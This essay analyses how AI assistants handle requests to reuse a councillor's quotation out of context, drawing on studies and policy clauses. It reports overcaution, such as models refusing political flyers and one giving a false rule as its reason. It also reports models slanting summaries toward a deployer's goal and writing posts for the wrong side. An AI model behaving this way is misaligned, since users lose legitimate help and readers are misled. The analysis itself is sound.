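If the user has pasted the minutes, or the assistant can find them online, the assistant can compare what the quotation is being used to suggest with what the minutes support, much as a human reviewer would. Without the minutes, the assistant can't tell what reading they would support, but that is no reason to assume the user wants to mislead people.

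The question about meaning applies to the text the user wants, which may not be the text they pasted. Someone might paste the five words only to ask where they come from. An innocent instruction can also produce a misleading result. The councillor's whole sentence is 74 characters long, so if a user asks for it in under 60, the assistant could easily return "I would close the library" and create the out-of-context quotation itself. A paraphrase such as "Councillor would close library only to save clinic" takes 50 characters and keeps the condition.

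The assistant can fulfil many requests without asking further questions. If a post represents a councillor's words fairly and the user will publish it under their own name, the assistant can write it, even if the user hopes it will end the councillor's career. The user's purpose matters mainly when the text would mislead an ordinary reader, because a good purpose, such as teaching or fact-checking, can make such a text harmless.

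Whether a post misrepresents who wrote it is a separate question from whether it uses a quotation fairly. If a request makes clear that the user wants posts by invented residents and that readers will take them for real, the assistant can decline to write them without checking the quotation against the minutes. Writing in a particular voice is not a problem in itself, since a user who asks for a post "from a mother of two" may well be one.

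The number of versions comes last because it is weak evidence about fairness. Their purpose is more informative. A request for eighty comments to post in the same discussion thread needs more justification than a request for versions in different lengths and languages.

### Strong and weak signs

A sign of misuse is strong if people with honest purposes rarely show it. The clearest sign is a request to remove the words that put a condition on the speaker's claim. A user who writes "leave out the bit about the clinic, it spoils it" has read the whole sentence and understood how those words limit the claim. Editors often cut quotations too, but usually to save space, and a paraphrase that keeps the condition will satisfy them.

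A request to pose as many people is about as strong a sign of misuse, particularly if the user also wants varied spelling or made-up biographies. It is also suspicious if a user asks to remove the date from an old remark, or rejects the full quotation after the assistant has supplied it. The assistant can see that rejection only if it offers the full quotation before deciding whether to refuse.

A hostile tone is a weak sign of misuse because angry people often quote accurately, and much misuse isn't hostile, such as the Kenyan tweets praising a minister. A political target is also a weak sign, because politicians' words are the ones the public most needs to argue about.

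Several weak signs of misuse don't necessarily add up to a strong one. A resident who is furious about the budget will probably write angrily, name a politician and paste a short quotation in the same message. These signs share one innocent cause, so a system that counts them as independent evidence will overestimate the risk.

A stated purpose is also weak evidence, because anyone can claim to be a journalist. The assistant can still use the claim to decide what to write. A journalist needs dates, sources and the surrounding sentences, and a compilation that includes them is of little use to someone who wants to smear the person quoted.

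### Responses between full help and refusal

An assistant that considers only complying or refusing will handle many of these requests badly. It has at least five other options, which it can combine.

| Response | When it fits | With the library quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the fuller quotation | The assistant has the source and the user may not have seen it | Write the post around the whole sentence |
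| Add the date and source | The words are complete but readers could connect them to the wrong event | State that the remark comes from a budget meeting in a year when the clinic was at risk |
| Ask one question | The answer would change what the assistant writes | Ask whether the user has the rest of the sentence |
| Help with the honest version | The user's argument doesn't depend on the distortion | Argue that the council should close neither building |
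| Decline one part | The rest of the request is acceptable | Write a post for the user to sign, but not the eighty invented residents |

It is best for the assistant to ask for source material. "Do you have a link to the meeting?" may turn up the missing words, while the assistant can't check the answer to "What do you plan to do with this?" One question is usually enough, because a resident who has to answer several questions before getting help to criticize a councillor will reasonably feel that the assistant is on the councillor's side.

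Adding missing context often stops a text from being misleading. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they open an article. They collected 6,000 previews, half of them misleading because of something left out. For the 500 misleading previews in the test set, they had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite the headline, adding no more than three words. The rewrites stopped 78% of these previews from being misleading when the model could rephrase freely, and 54% when it had to keep the original style and structure as far as possible.

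About two thirds of the misleading previews were misleading because they left out background or conditions, as the library quotation does. Rewriting the headline fixed 88% of the cases in which the words were the main problem, but only 46% of those in which the picture was. Adding a date to the caption may therefore not be enough when the councillor's sentence appears under a photograph of the locked library, and the assistant should suggest a different picture.

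An AI system judged whether each new headline had worked, although human annotators who checked a sample of 100 agreed with about 95% of its judgements. A bigger problem with applying these figures is that they cover only the texts, not what users want. Adding the clinic to the library posts removes the false impression, but a user who wanted that impression will delete the addition.

A vague warning helps much less than supplying the missing words. When Li and colleagues told models that a preview was misleading but not why, the success rate of the rewrites fell to 17%. People probably need the explanation too. A resident who reads "the councillor was talking about a choice between the library and the clinic" knows what to fix, which they couldn't learn from "This quotation may lack context."

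### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models to trust users a good deal. OpenAI's essay illustrates the principle "Assume best intentions" with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification. By the same reasoning, someone who wants a harsh post about a councillor should get the post without a lecture on civility.

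OpenAI's specification lets users override some of its instructions, including the defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, if they do so explicitly. This lets people ask for one-sided arguments, which they need for speeches, debates and campaign leaflets. But the default on objectivity may therefore not stop an assistant from writing the clipped library posts, so the company has to rely on its rules about harm and its usage policies.

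OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a commitment not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation or the erosion of participation in civic processes. That description would fit several hundred fake submissions to a public consultation, but it hardly fits a single resident's misleading post. The document also warns that an assistant can make a mistake by sharing "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" that social media may then amplify. An assistant that took the five words at face value could do this even if the user meant no harm.

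An earlier version of the specification, from February 2025, allowed the assistant to transform sensitive material that users supplied but barred it from facilitating "targeted manipulation of political views", according to thezvi's commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Such a permission makes sense for translating or summarizing a clipped quotation that the user already has. It is a weaker argument for writing eighty new posts around one, since the assistant would then supply most of the content.

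OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an update of 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for posts about "the councillor's plan to close the library" contains a false premise, because no such plan exists. The natural response is to correct it and then help with any criticism that remains. In September 2025, OpenAI had already adopted a new approach to refusals, which it calls "safe completion" and expected to make answers near safety boundaries more helpful and transparent. The company also cautions that its models don't yet fully follow the specification.

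Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would be best across all of them. Most people who paste the five words and ask for a post have probably just seen them online. Writing the post around the whole sentence serves those people well and gives little to the few who wanted the distortion. A request for three hundred invented residents is much less likely to come mostly from honest people.

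Under the constitution, Claude can write persuasively at a user's request without being dishonest itself, so any reason to decline the clipped posts has to be the harm to readers and to the councillor. Claude is also expected to be open when it declines all or part of a task, and not to pass off a deliberately weaker result as its best work. An assistant that restores the missing words should therefore tell the user.

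### Six requests about the councillor

A reporter on the local paper pastes the transcripts of all thirty-four speeches and asks for every complaint about the library's heating bill. The assistant should help in full, because it has the sources and the reporter has asked for remarks on a particular subject. It should give each quotation with its date and the sentences around it. It should also mention that the other thirty speeches defend the library, which the reporter may want to know before writing. It doesn't need to ask for proof that the user is a reporter, since the compilation would be fine for anyone.

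A comedian wants a monologue for a revue in which the councillor announces "I would close the library" and goes on to close the swimming pool, the duck pond and finally the council. The assistant should write it, because the audience won't mistake it for council business. The answer changes if the comedian also wants a poster with the councillor's photograph and the five words in quotation marks, because people would see the quotation without the rest of the joke. The assistant could write the monologue and suggest adding the line about the duck pond and the name of the show to the poster.

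A resident has seen the five words in a neighbourhood group and asks for one furious post about them. The assistant should look for the minutes. If it finds them, it should give the resident the whole sentence and offer to write a post responding to it. The resident may still be furious, since the councillor did rank the library below the clinic. If the minutes aren't online, the assistant can ask whether the resident has the rest of the remark. If not, it can write a post in which the resident says a neighbour has quoted the councillor this way and asks the councillor what they meant. This makes clear how little the resident knows, and it may get a reply.

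A campaigner pastes the whole sentence and asks for ten posts that use only the first five words, because "the clinic part muddies the message". The assistant should decline to shorten the quotation, explain why in a sentence, and offer ten posts that include the condition. It can't stop the campaigner from deleting the condition afterwards. But the campaigner can use the posts it offers to criticize what the councillor said, and loses only the false impression that the shortened quotation would create. The assistant should do the same if asked for one post, though a mistake would matter less.

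A consultant asks for three hundred submissions to the council's budget consultation, each written as if from a different named resident, some with spelling mistakes. Every submission would quote the councillor's whole sentence fairly, but officials would believe that three hundred people had written to them. The assistant should decline to write them and offer a single submission in the client's name, or a page that explains the issue and invites residents to write in.

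The consultant may reply that the residents are real and have agreed. The assistant can then ask whether each of them will read and approve the text before it goes out. If so, it can help with an ordinary form letter. It should still leave out the deliberate spelling mistakes, since their only apparent purpose is to hide that the letters have the same author.

Reasonable reviewers could still disagree about the last request. A residents' association wants an article for its website arguing that the councillor posed a false choice, because nobody had proposed closing the clinic and the finance officer had listed other savings. The article quotes the councillor's full sentence in its opening paragraph, with the date and a link to the minutes. The association wants the headline "'I would close the library,' says councillor".

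The assistant has good reasons to write it as requested. Newspapers often put part of a quotation in a headline, and anyone who reads the opening paragraph will learn the condition. The association is also making a serious argument about the budget, which its readers can check.

But many people will see only the headline. Li and colleagues cite research finding that social media users share more than 75% of links without clicking on them. The association's own argument also counts against its headline. If the clinic was never at risk, the condition for closing the library was never met, and the councillor's words gave no reason to expect a closure.

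On balance, the assistant should write the article and propose a headline such as "Library or clinic? The councillor's false choice", which makes the association's point better than the quotation does. If the association insists on its original headline for a website, it seems right to decline only the headline, because it will be shared separately from the article. The case for refusing is much weaker in a printed newsletter, with the whole quoted sentence directly underneath in large type. Some reviewers would allow the headline in both places because they think a company shouldn't hold a residents' association to a stricter standard than a newspaper.

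### Where the assistant's judgement is unreliable

These answers assume that the assistant can tell a misleading text from a fair one. The benchmark Yi built from the dataset of fact-checked claims suggests that it can do so only partly. Yi gave five AI models each claim with a short description of who made it, when and in what setting, but withheld the fact-checkers' evidence. The models had to state what a reader would probably conclude, then pick the mechanism that made the claim misleading or choose "not misleading".

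The models were good at predicting the reader's conclusion. Between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference version, depending on the model. A model had helped draft the reference versions, so some of the agreement may come from AI systems describing things in similar ways.

The models were much worse at identifying the mechanism. Yi scored them with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds the items in each category without mislabelling others. The scores ranged from 0.17 for a small Qwen model to 0.52 for Claude Fable 5. On omission, which covers most clipped quotations, no model scored above 0.46.

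For four of the five models, the hardest category was "not misleading", with scores from 0.03 to 0.39. The fifth, Gemma, scored 0.18 on it but did worse on some other categories. Yi suggests that fair claims may look suspicious when the evidence is missing. That would be worrying for anyone with an honest request, but the result is uncertain because the dataset contains so few fair claims. A model can therefore score badly either by labelling fair claims as misleading or by labelling a modest number of misleading claims as fair, and the score doesn't distinguish these errors.

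The news-preview study measured false alarms more directly, because half of its test items were fair and the models could read the full article. A small Qwen model wrongly flagged about 5% of the fair previews and caught 42% of the misleading ones. A version trained to reason step by step caught 71% but wrongly flagged about 32% of the fair ones. When a much larger Qwen model reasoned step by step, its false-alarm rate rose from about 4% to 19%, and it caught no more of the misleading previews. Li and colleagues think that reasoning models tend to exaggerate minor, harmless differences between a preview and its article.

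Newer models may do better on both tests. For now, an assistant that has only a suspicion should look up the source rather than refuse. Yi similarly recommends using short descriptions of a claim to make a first assessment, which then guides the search for evidence.

The assistant may also slant true material when the organization deploying it has an interest in the outcome. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should choose a particular insurance plan, each with three favourable and three unfavourable facts. Every model summarized the same facts, in the same order, twice. For one summary, its standing instructions were to give concise decision support based only on the facts. For the other, they gave it a role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment in the plan. Only the instructions changed, so they probably caused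 any differences between the two summaries.

The researchers tested eight models in 12 configurations, counting a model separately with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the models had a goal, the share of unfavourable facts that their summaries included fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%, but the presentation changed. In one pair of summaries, an annual limit of $8,900 on the family's costs became "just $8,900", and the lack of cover outside the plan's network became an "emergency safety net".

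An AI judge scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. Giving the model a goal raised the average score by 0.20, roughly equivalent to one fact in five moving from neutral to favourable wording. This increase was statistically significant in all 12 configurations. Favourable facts also tended to move ahead of unfavourable ones, with an average shift of 0.11, equivalent to about eleven more pairs in every hundred having the favourable fact first. The shift in order was significant in 11 of the 12 configurations.

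A slanted summary isn't always misleading. Two people compared the summaries in the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which summary in each pair was written with the goal. They picked that summary as giving a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements of the high-scoring pairs and 14% of those of the low-scoring pairs. The models had no instruction to mislead anyone, and the scenarios contained no quotations, so the study is only indirect evidence about the library posts.

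An assistant that offers the honest version could still slant it. Suppose a group that opposes the councillor runs an assistant with standing instructions to build support for its campaign. If a user asks for a balanced page of the councillor's remarks, the assistant might include every speech but put the four complaints at the top and describe the other thirty as "reassurances". Each quotation would be complete, so checking for missing words would not reveal the slant.

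Giannouris and colleagues gave two small models a short instruction to keep their goal but avoid biased framing, cover every fact, and neither soften nor amplify any of them. The slant in their wording fell by nearly two thirds in both models. A campaign group could add the same instruction to its own assistant, then run a few requests with and without the campaign goal and compare the pages.

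## What wrong refusals and missed misuse cost

An assistant that is too wary of short or embarrassing quotations will let down people who need them for honest work. Reporters and historians collect politicians' statements, as do opposition researchers, who look for weaknesses in a rival candidate's record on behalf of campaigns. Fact-checkers have to repeat a misleading quotation to correct it, and satirists often exaggerate real remarks. A resident who wants to complain about the councillor also needs the councillor's words.

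Many of these people lose only a few minutes, because they can rephrase the request or write the text themselves. A reporter close to a deadline or a campaigner who struggles with written English loses more. A mayor's critics may need an assistant to help them write to the mayor, who has a press office and hardly needs one to reply. If a company's assistant refuses both sides equally often, the side with less help of its own loses more.

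Missed misuse mainly harms people outside the conversation. Readers of the library posts are misled, and the councillor has to answer for a plan that doesn't exist. Honest critics may suffer too, because a politician who has been quoted out of context once can more easily dismiss the next quotation, even if it is fair.

### How often assistants refuse political requests

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, asked ten AI models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about governments and leaders. It sent the requests from Australia in March 2026. The models refused 14% of requests about five places that rarely or never punish such criticism, including Britain and the United States, and 34% of requests about five countries that do punish it, including China and Thailand.

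Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the widest gaps in refusal rates, 16% versus 59%. It wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. It refused a flyer about Turkey's president with the explanation that its rule covered "any political figure, regardless of country". The Oversight Board could find no such rule, and warned that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. A user who believed the explanation would have given up on a request that the model granted for other leaders.

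Protesters in Thailand can go to prison over a flyer, so some caution is understandable. But refusing also denies help to exiles and foreign campaigners, who may face much less danger. The averages are more reliable than any ranking of the models, because the board's text and one of its tables are inconsistent about several models, including Gemini 3 Flash.

The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression, tested eight models with 64 lawful but controversial requests each. Twenty-four were for the arguments behind a position, such as the view that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. The other 40 were for a Facebook post promoting a position. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

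| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

The gap between the first two columns matters here because people who ask for posts about a quotation usually want something to publish. Claude Sonnet 4 explained every position but wrote only 58% of the posts. The researchers sent each request once and chose the topics themselves, so small differences between models mean little.

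Refusals had already become less common. In February 2024, Anthropic's model fulfilled 36% of a smaller set of requests, Google's 46% and OpenAI's 71%. Companies have since replaced the 2025 models, and the newer ones probably refuse less. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 wrongly refused 0.09% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects when developers used it directly, and 0.47% in the company's own app. These figures cover 16 policy areas, most unrelated to politics, and depend on which requests Anthropic counted as legitimate.

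Counting refusals also misses cases in which the assistant writes the wrong thing. Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned news headlines into opinion questions and asked a GPT model and a DeepSeek model for social media posts answering yes or no. Neither model refused any request. When asked for a post answering no, each model wrote one answering yes 22% of the time. When asked for a post answering yes, GPT wrote one answering no 11% of the time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time. Another AI model classified the posts, so some of these mismatches may be classification errors.

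A user who asks for one post will notice if it argues for the wrong side. A library supporters' group that asks for eighty posts against closing the library might not read them all, and at an error rate of 22%, about eighteen would argue for closing it.

### Uneven treatment of political sides

Wrong refusals do more damage if they fall mainly on one political side. Suppose an assistant wrongly refuses 2% of requests from the councillor's supporters and 8% of an equal number of requests from opponents. The overall rate is 5%, but opponents receive four fifths of the wrong refusals.

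Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for this kind of imbalance. They wrote 50 pairs of topics from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each. An AI judge compared the two answers in each pair for differences in tone and framing. Assistants can themselves quote people out of context, and the judge's checklist of 38 techniques included choosing only quotations that suit one narrative and leaving out the background needed to understand a statement.

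On a scale where 100% means no difference in treatment, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4%, the highest of the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5% and GPT-5.5 38.0%. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model on about a thousand prompts, rewarding it for balanced and useful answers, and its score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%.

A second measure, confusingly named Helpfulness Consistency, tracks excessive caution. The judge rated each answer separately and the researchers averaged the ratings, so a model that refused both sides every time would score badly despite treating them alike. The Qwen model's score rose from 51.6% to 95.1% after training, compared with 76.3% for GPT-5.5.

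An earlier test by Anthropic researchers comes closer to measuring uneven refusals, because it checks whether a model gives comparable help with opposing requests. GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. Most leading models therefore seem fairly even about whether they help, but less so about how they write.

The low scores for tone may not all reflect bias. Two politicians with different records may deserve different treatment, and a judge looking for symmetry could mistake accuracy for bias. But Anthropic noticed a similar pattern in its own models, with Claude Opus 4.8 more likely than Claude Opus 5 to write a fuller case for one side or attach disclaimers to only one, especially in persuasive essays.

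A company could make its assistant more even-handed by having it hedge or refuse equally often on both sides, but that would only spread the harm of unhelpful answers across both. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, balance of tone improved, but helpfulness fell by about as much.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a filter that treats both sides alike and rarely makes mistakes can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask an assistant for posts about a politician's quotation, and 100 of the requests are misuse. The filter catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 requests. The numbers in the second column are also invented and assume an error rate ten times lower.

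| | 5% error rate | 0.5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Legitimate requests flagged | 495 | About 50 |
| All flags | 585 | About 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 15% | About 65% |
| Misuse missed | 10 | 10 |

With the 5% error rate, the filter is right about roughly 95% of all requests, yet 85% of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Legitimate requests are so much more common than misuse that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the misuse the filter catches.

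The base rate of misuse matters as much as the quality of the filter. If 10 of the 10,000 requests were misuse, only about 15% of even the better filter's flags would be correct. The base rate for posts about quotations is unknown. Anthropic's figures from before the 2026 midterms imply that about one election conversation in 250 broke the company's election rules, if the two published shares describe the same conversations. At that rate, about 7% of the first filter's flags would be correct.

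An error rate of 5% is also optimistic for this task. In the study of misleading news previews, the small Qwen model with a false alarm rate that low missed more than half of the misleading previews. If its error rates were the same on these 10,000 requests, about 8% of its flags would be correct. The version trained to reason step by step raised many more false alarms, and about 2% of its flags would be correct.

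### When a refusal does more good than harm

A flag that is probably wrong can still justify a refusal if the misuse would be harmful enough. People accept many false alarms from a smoke detector for the same reason. An assistant therefore needs a threshold for how likely misuse has to be before refusing is the better choice.

Let *p* be the probability that a request is misuse, *H* the harm if the misuse goes ahead, and *B* the benefit of helping a legitimate user. A refusal may not prevent all the harm, because the user can write the post by hand or use another tool. Let *c* be the share of the harm it prevents.

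Refusing prevents harm only if the request is misuse, so its expected gain is *p* × *c* × *H*. It costs something only if the request is legitimate, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. The assistant should refuse when the gain is larger:

*pcH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Adding *pB* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *cH* gives the threshold:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *cH*)

Suppose a misleading batch of posts does twenty times as much harm as an honest batch does good, so that *H* = 20*B*. If a refusal prevents all the harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold is 1/3, or about 33%.

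Of the flags from the filter with the 5% error rate, 15% are correct, which lies between the two thresholds. If refusals prevent all the harm, refusing the 585 flagged requests prevents harm worth 1,800*B*, and legitimate users lose 495*B*. If refusals prevent only a tenth of the harm, they prevent 180*B* while legitimate users still lose 495*B*, so the company would do better to help everyone. Refusing and helping are equally good when refusals prevent a little over a quarter of the harm. With the better filter, 65% of flags are correct, so the company should refuse flagged requests whether refusals prevent all of the harm or a tenth of it.

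Opponents of restrictions often argue that a determined user will go elsewhere, but this counts against refusing only if people with bad intentions are better than honest users at finding alternatives, or more persistent. If honest users recover nine tenths of the benefit by using another tool, a refusal deprives them of only a tenth of *B*, and the threshold falls back to about 5%. It seems plausible that a paid consultant has this advantage over a resident writing one post, but less plausible that an angry resident has it over a newspaper.

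The 15% is also an average. A flagged user who asked the assistant to drop the words about the clinic is much more likely to intend misuse than one who only sounds angry. A reviewer should apply the threshold to each request separately, using what is known about it, which may justify refusing a few of the 585 and helping with the rest.

Companies already tolerate more false alarms where they expect more harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity while it worked to reduce its filters' false positives. A successful cyberattack can disable a hospital, so it is hard to argue that a misleading post about a library calls for an equally wide margin.

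### What is hard to measure

The formula needs four numbers, and a company has poor estimates of all of them.

The harm is hard to value because it depends on how many people see and believe the posts after the assistant has written the text. The benefit is no easier to value. If a refusal discourages a reporter from comparing thirty-four speeches, nobody sees the article that would have resulted. Some people stop asking after one refusal, so the requests they would have made never appear in any record.

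The share of harm that refusals prevent may be the hardest to measure. A company can see whether a refused user rewords the request in the same account, but not whether the user opens a rival's app. It could ask a sample of refused users what they did next, though those with something to hide would have little reason to answer.

To estimate the base rate, reviewers would have to check a random sample of all requests, including unflagged ones. In the example, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged requests are misuse, so a reviewer would read about 940 of them, on average, to find one. For each request, the reviewer might also have to find the original speech. This takes a lot of work, but without it a company can't tell whether its filter misses very little of the misuse or most of it.

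Partial help makes some of this uncertainty less important. Suppose the assistant answers all 585 flagged requests by writing the post around the whole quotation. Legitimate users keep nine tenths of the benefit, losing the rest to extra length or an unwanted caveat. If this prevents a tenth of the harm, as a refusal did in the pessimistic case, the gain is still 180*B*, but the loss to legitimate users falls from 495*B* to about 50*B*. Refusing every flagged request would give the same result if the filter were ten times more accurate.

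Some users will delete the restored words, so partial help may prevent less harm than a refusal. In this example, partial help would still be worthwhile if it prevented only 3% of the harm. It works less well when a consultant asks for help posing as three hundred residents, because an honest version for one signatory gives the consultant almost nothing they wanted. Offering that version is close to a plain refusal, but the request is also much stronger evidence of misuse.

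### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports how the company's models handled 300 harmful requests about elections, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one mistake.

Anthropic also simulated longer conversations in which a user tried to run an influence operation step by step. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94% of the time. These tests did not include the extra monitoring that Anthropic applies when people use the models.

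The results are good evidence that the models can separate obvious election misuse from ordinary campaigning. They also make it less likely that a company must refuse many honest requests to stop crude deception. But a perfect score on 300 legitimate requests leaves some room for error, since a model that wrongly refuses 1% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that score. If 1% of real requests were misuse, that model would wrongly refuse 99 of every 10,000 requests and correctly refuse at most 100.

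Half the test requests were harmful, a far higher share than is likely in real use. Anthropic describes the influence operations in terms of fake personas, fabricated content and deceptive amplification, but someone who posts the councillor's five words under their own name uses none of these. A model could score well by recognizing all three tactics and still write the library posts, or refuse an honest post because it contained a short quotation about a politician.

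The later tests have the same gap. In July Anthropic added twelve scenarios, each played out in ten conversations, and Claude Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout 91% of the conversations. The scenarios Anthropic names include cloning an official's voice and packaging fabricated election claims to go viral. In one related test, Opus 5 declined to write fictional people's reactions to a debate because the posts could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. That is relevant to mass variation, but the problem was the invented speakers. In September the company reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in long conversations about influence operations, so these results can get worse from one model to the next.

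Outside tests would help, since companies choose their own examples and grade the answers. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 older models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation than on the rules as a whole. In April Anthropic said it was working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organizations to review how its models handle free expression. That review could test wrong refusals more independently.

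### Rare but large campaigns

The calculations so far treat every misuse request as equally harmful. Someone who favours a stricter rule could object that most misleading posts reach almost nobody, while one large campaign might change an election. If so, a company should accept many wrong refusals to prevent the rare disaster.

The objection can change the answer. Suppose 99 of the 100 misuse requests each do 20*B* of harm, and the last is part of a campaign that does 5,000*B*. The average rises to about 70*B*. Even if refusals prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold drops from 33% to about 13%, so it becomes right to refuse everyone in the group where 15% of flags are correct.

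But large campaigns are also the hardest to stop by refusing a request. They tend to have staff, money and other tools, so a refusal may delay them by an afternoon. If refusing the large campaign prevents only 1% of its harm, while refusing the others still prevents 10% of theirs, the threshold goes back up to about 29%, and the company should help the 15% group. The threshold depends on how much harm a refusal would prevent, so even an enormous harm adds little to the case for refusing if a refusal barely reduces it.

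Large campaigns also leave more evidence than a single request does. An operator who runs eighty accounts has to ask for eighty personas, or return day after day for batches of fifty posts. A company can investigate and ban that account without refusing the thousands of people who asked for something similar once, and the ban probably prevents more harm than turning down one message. The few influence operations known to have spread widely relied heavily on their own channels, such as radio stations or front organizations, which a stricter rule about quotations would not have taken away.

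This reply is weaker when a campaign needs only one request. A well-known politician's staff could ask for a single clipped quotation, put it in an advertisement and show it to millions of people, as Romney's campaign did without any AI. There would be no pattern of accounts to detect. The assistant's best evidence would be the quotation itself, so it makes sense to check the source more carefully when a request mentions paid advertising or a very large audience.

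Benefits can be just as uneven. Most honest posts about a councillor change nothing, but occasionally a reporter's collection of old quotations exposes a lie that matters to a whole country. A company that lowers its threshold for refusing because of the rare disastrous campaign should also consider the rare important story this would obstruct.

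## How a rule could be worded and tested

After weighing these tradeoffs, a company still needs a written rule that its reviewers and model can apply. The rule could be based on what a message makes readers believe, intent to deceive, dishonest conduct such as inventing speakers, or the number of messages. AI companies' current policies mix these approaches, so it helps to test each one separately on the same requests.

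### Four draft clauses

These clauses are the author's illustrations, and no company uses them.

- Content: "Do not present a person's genuine words so that an ordinary reader would form a materially different view of what the person said or thinks from the one the full source supports."
- Intent: "Do not use a person's genuine words in order to deceive others about what that person said or thinks."
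- Conduct: "Do not present messages as coming from people who do not exist or have not approved them, and do not hide who organized or paid for them."
- Scale: "Do not produce more than twenty versions of a message about one person's words, whether or not the messages are accurate."

The table applies them to seven requests about the councillor. The first five would mislead readers, and the last two are honest. Every user except the resident has read the full source.

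| Request | Content | Intent | Conduct | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaigner wants ten signed posts using the five clipped words | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A resident who has seen only the clipped words wants one post repeating them | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A critic wants a page of four complaints headed "What the councillor says about our library" | Caught | Unclear | Missed | Missed |
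| A blogger wants the whole sentence under a photograph of the library locked for repairs | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| A consultant wants 300 letters from invented residents, all quoting the whole sentence | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The supporters' group wants eighty accurate posts in its own name | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly caught |
| A teacher wants thirty misleading posts, labelled as such, for a lesson | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Wrongly caught |

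The content clause misses only the consultant, but the table overstates how well it works by assuming that the reviewer has the minutes and all thirty-four speeches. The clause also catches the page of complaints only because it includes the words "or thinks", since the councillor did say all four things. Those words require reviewers to decide what a politician really thinks, which people will dispute much more often than what the politician said. With a narrower wording, reviewers could instead check whether a compilation's contents match its heading.

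A company should judge a text separately from the user. The resident's post, for example, would mislead people, so the assistant should change it, but the resident has done nothing that deserves a warning.

An intent clause avoids blaming that resident, but it depends on what users reveal. A campaigner who says the clinic "muddies the message" would break the clause, while one who makes the same cut without explaining why might not. The critic's result is unclear because the critic may sincerely believe the four complaints show the councillor's true opinion.

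A reviewer can often apply the conduct clause without finding a transcript of the original remarks. But the clause doesn't cover distortions that people publish under their own names, and its ban on hiding the organizer could restrict some honest people. For example, a tenant whose landlord sits on the council might have good reason to hand out an unsigned leaflet, which the ban would forbid. The clause would be fairer if it banned invented supporters and concealed sponsors but allowed ordinary anonymity.

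The scale clause does worst, because it stops both honest requests and catches only one of the five that would mislead people. The campaigner's ten posts fall under the limit, and a user who wanted two hundred could ask for twenty in each of ten conversations. OpenAI's rule against "scaled" campaign messaging gives no number. That makes the rule harder to evade, but a volunteer who wants a dozen posts can't tell whether it applies.

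The content and conduct clauses together give the right result on all seven requests. This is weak evidence, since the requests were chosen to show where the clauses differ, not to represent what people usually ask for. Still, the comparison suggests other uses for intent and scale. Intent can help a reviewer decide whether to warn or ban someone, and a large number of messages can be a reason to look more closely.

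### How YouTube treats clips

Video and social media platforms have rules about the same sort of material. YouTube bans content that someone has "technically manipulated or doctored in a way that misleads users" if it may also pose "a serious risk of egregious harm". This "usually" means manipulation that goes "beyond clips taken out of context". One of YouTube's examples is a video doctored to make a government official appear dead.

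YouTube's 2020 wording left out "usually", but the company has since added the word, which gives it room to act against an occasional clip. YouTube's *Elections misinformation policies* repeat the newer wording.

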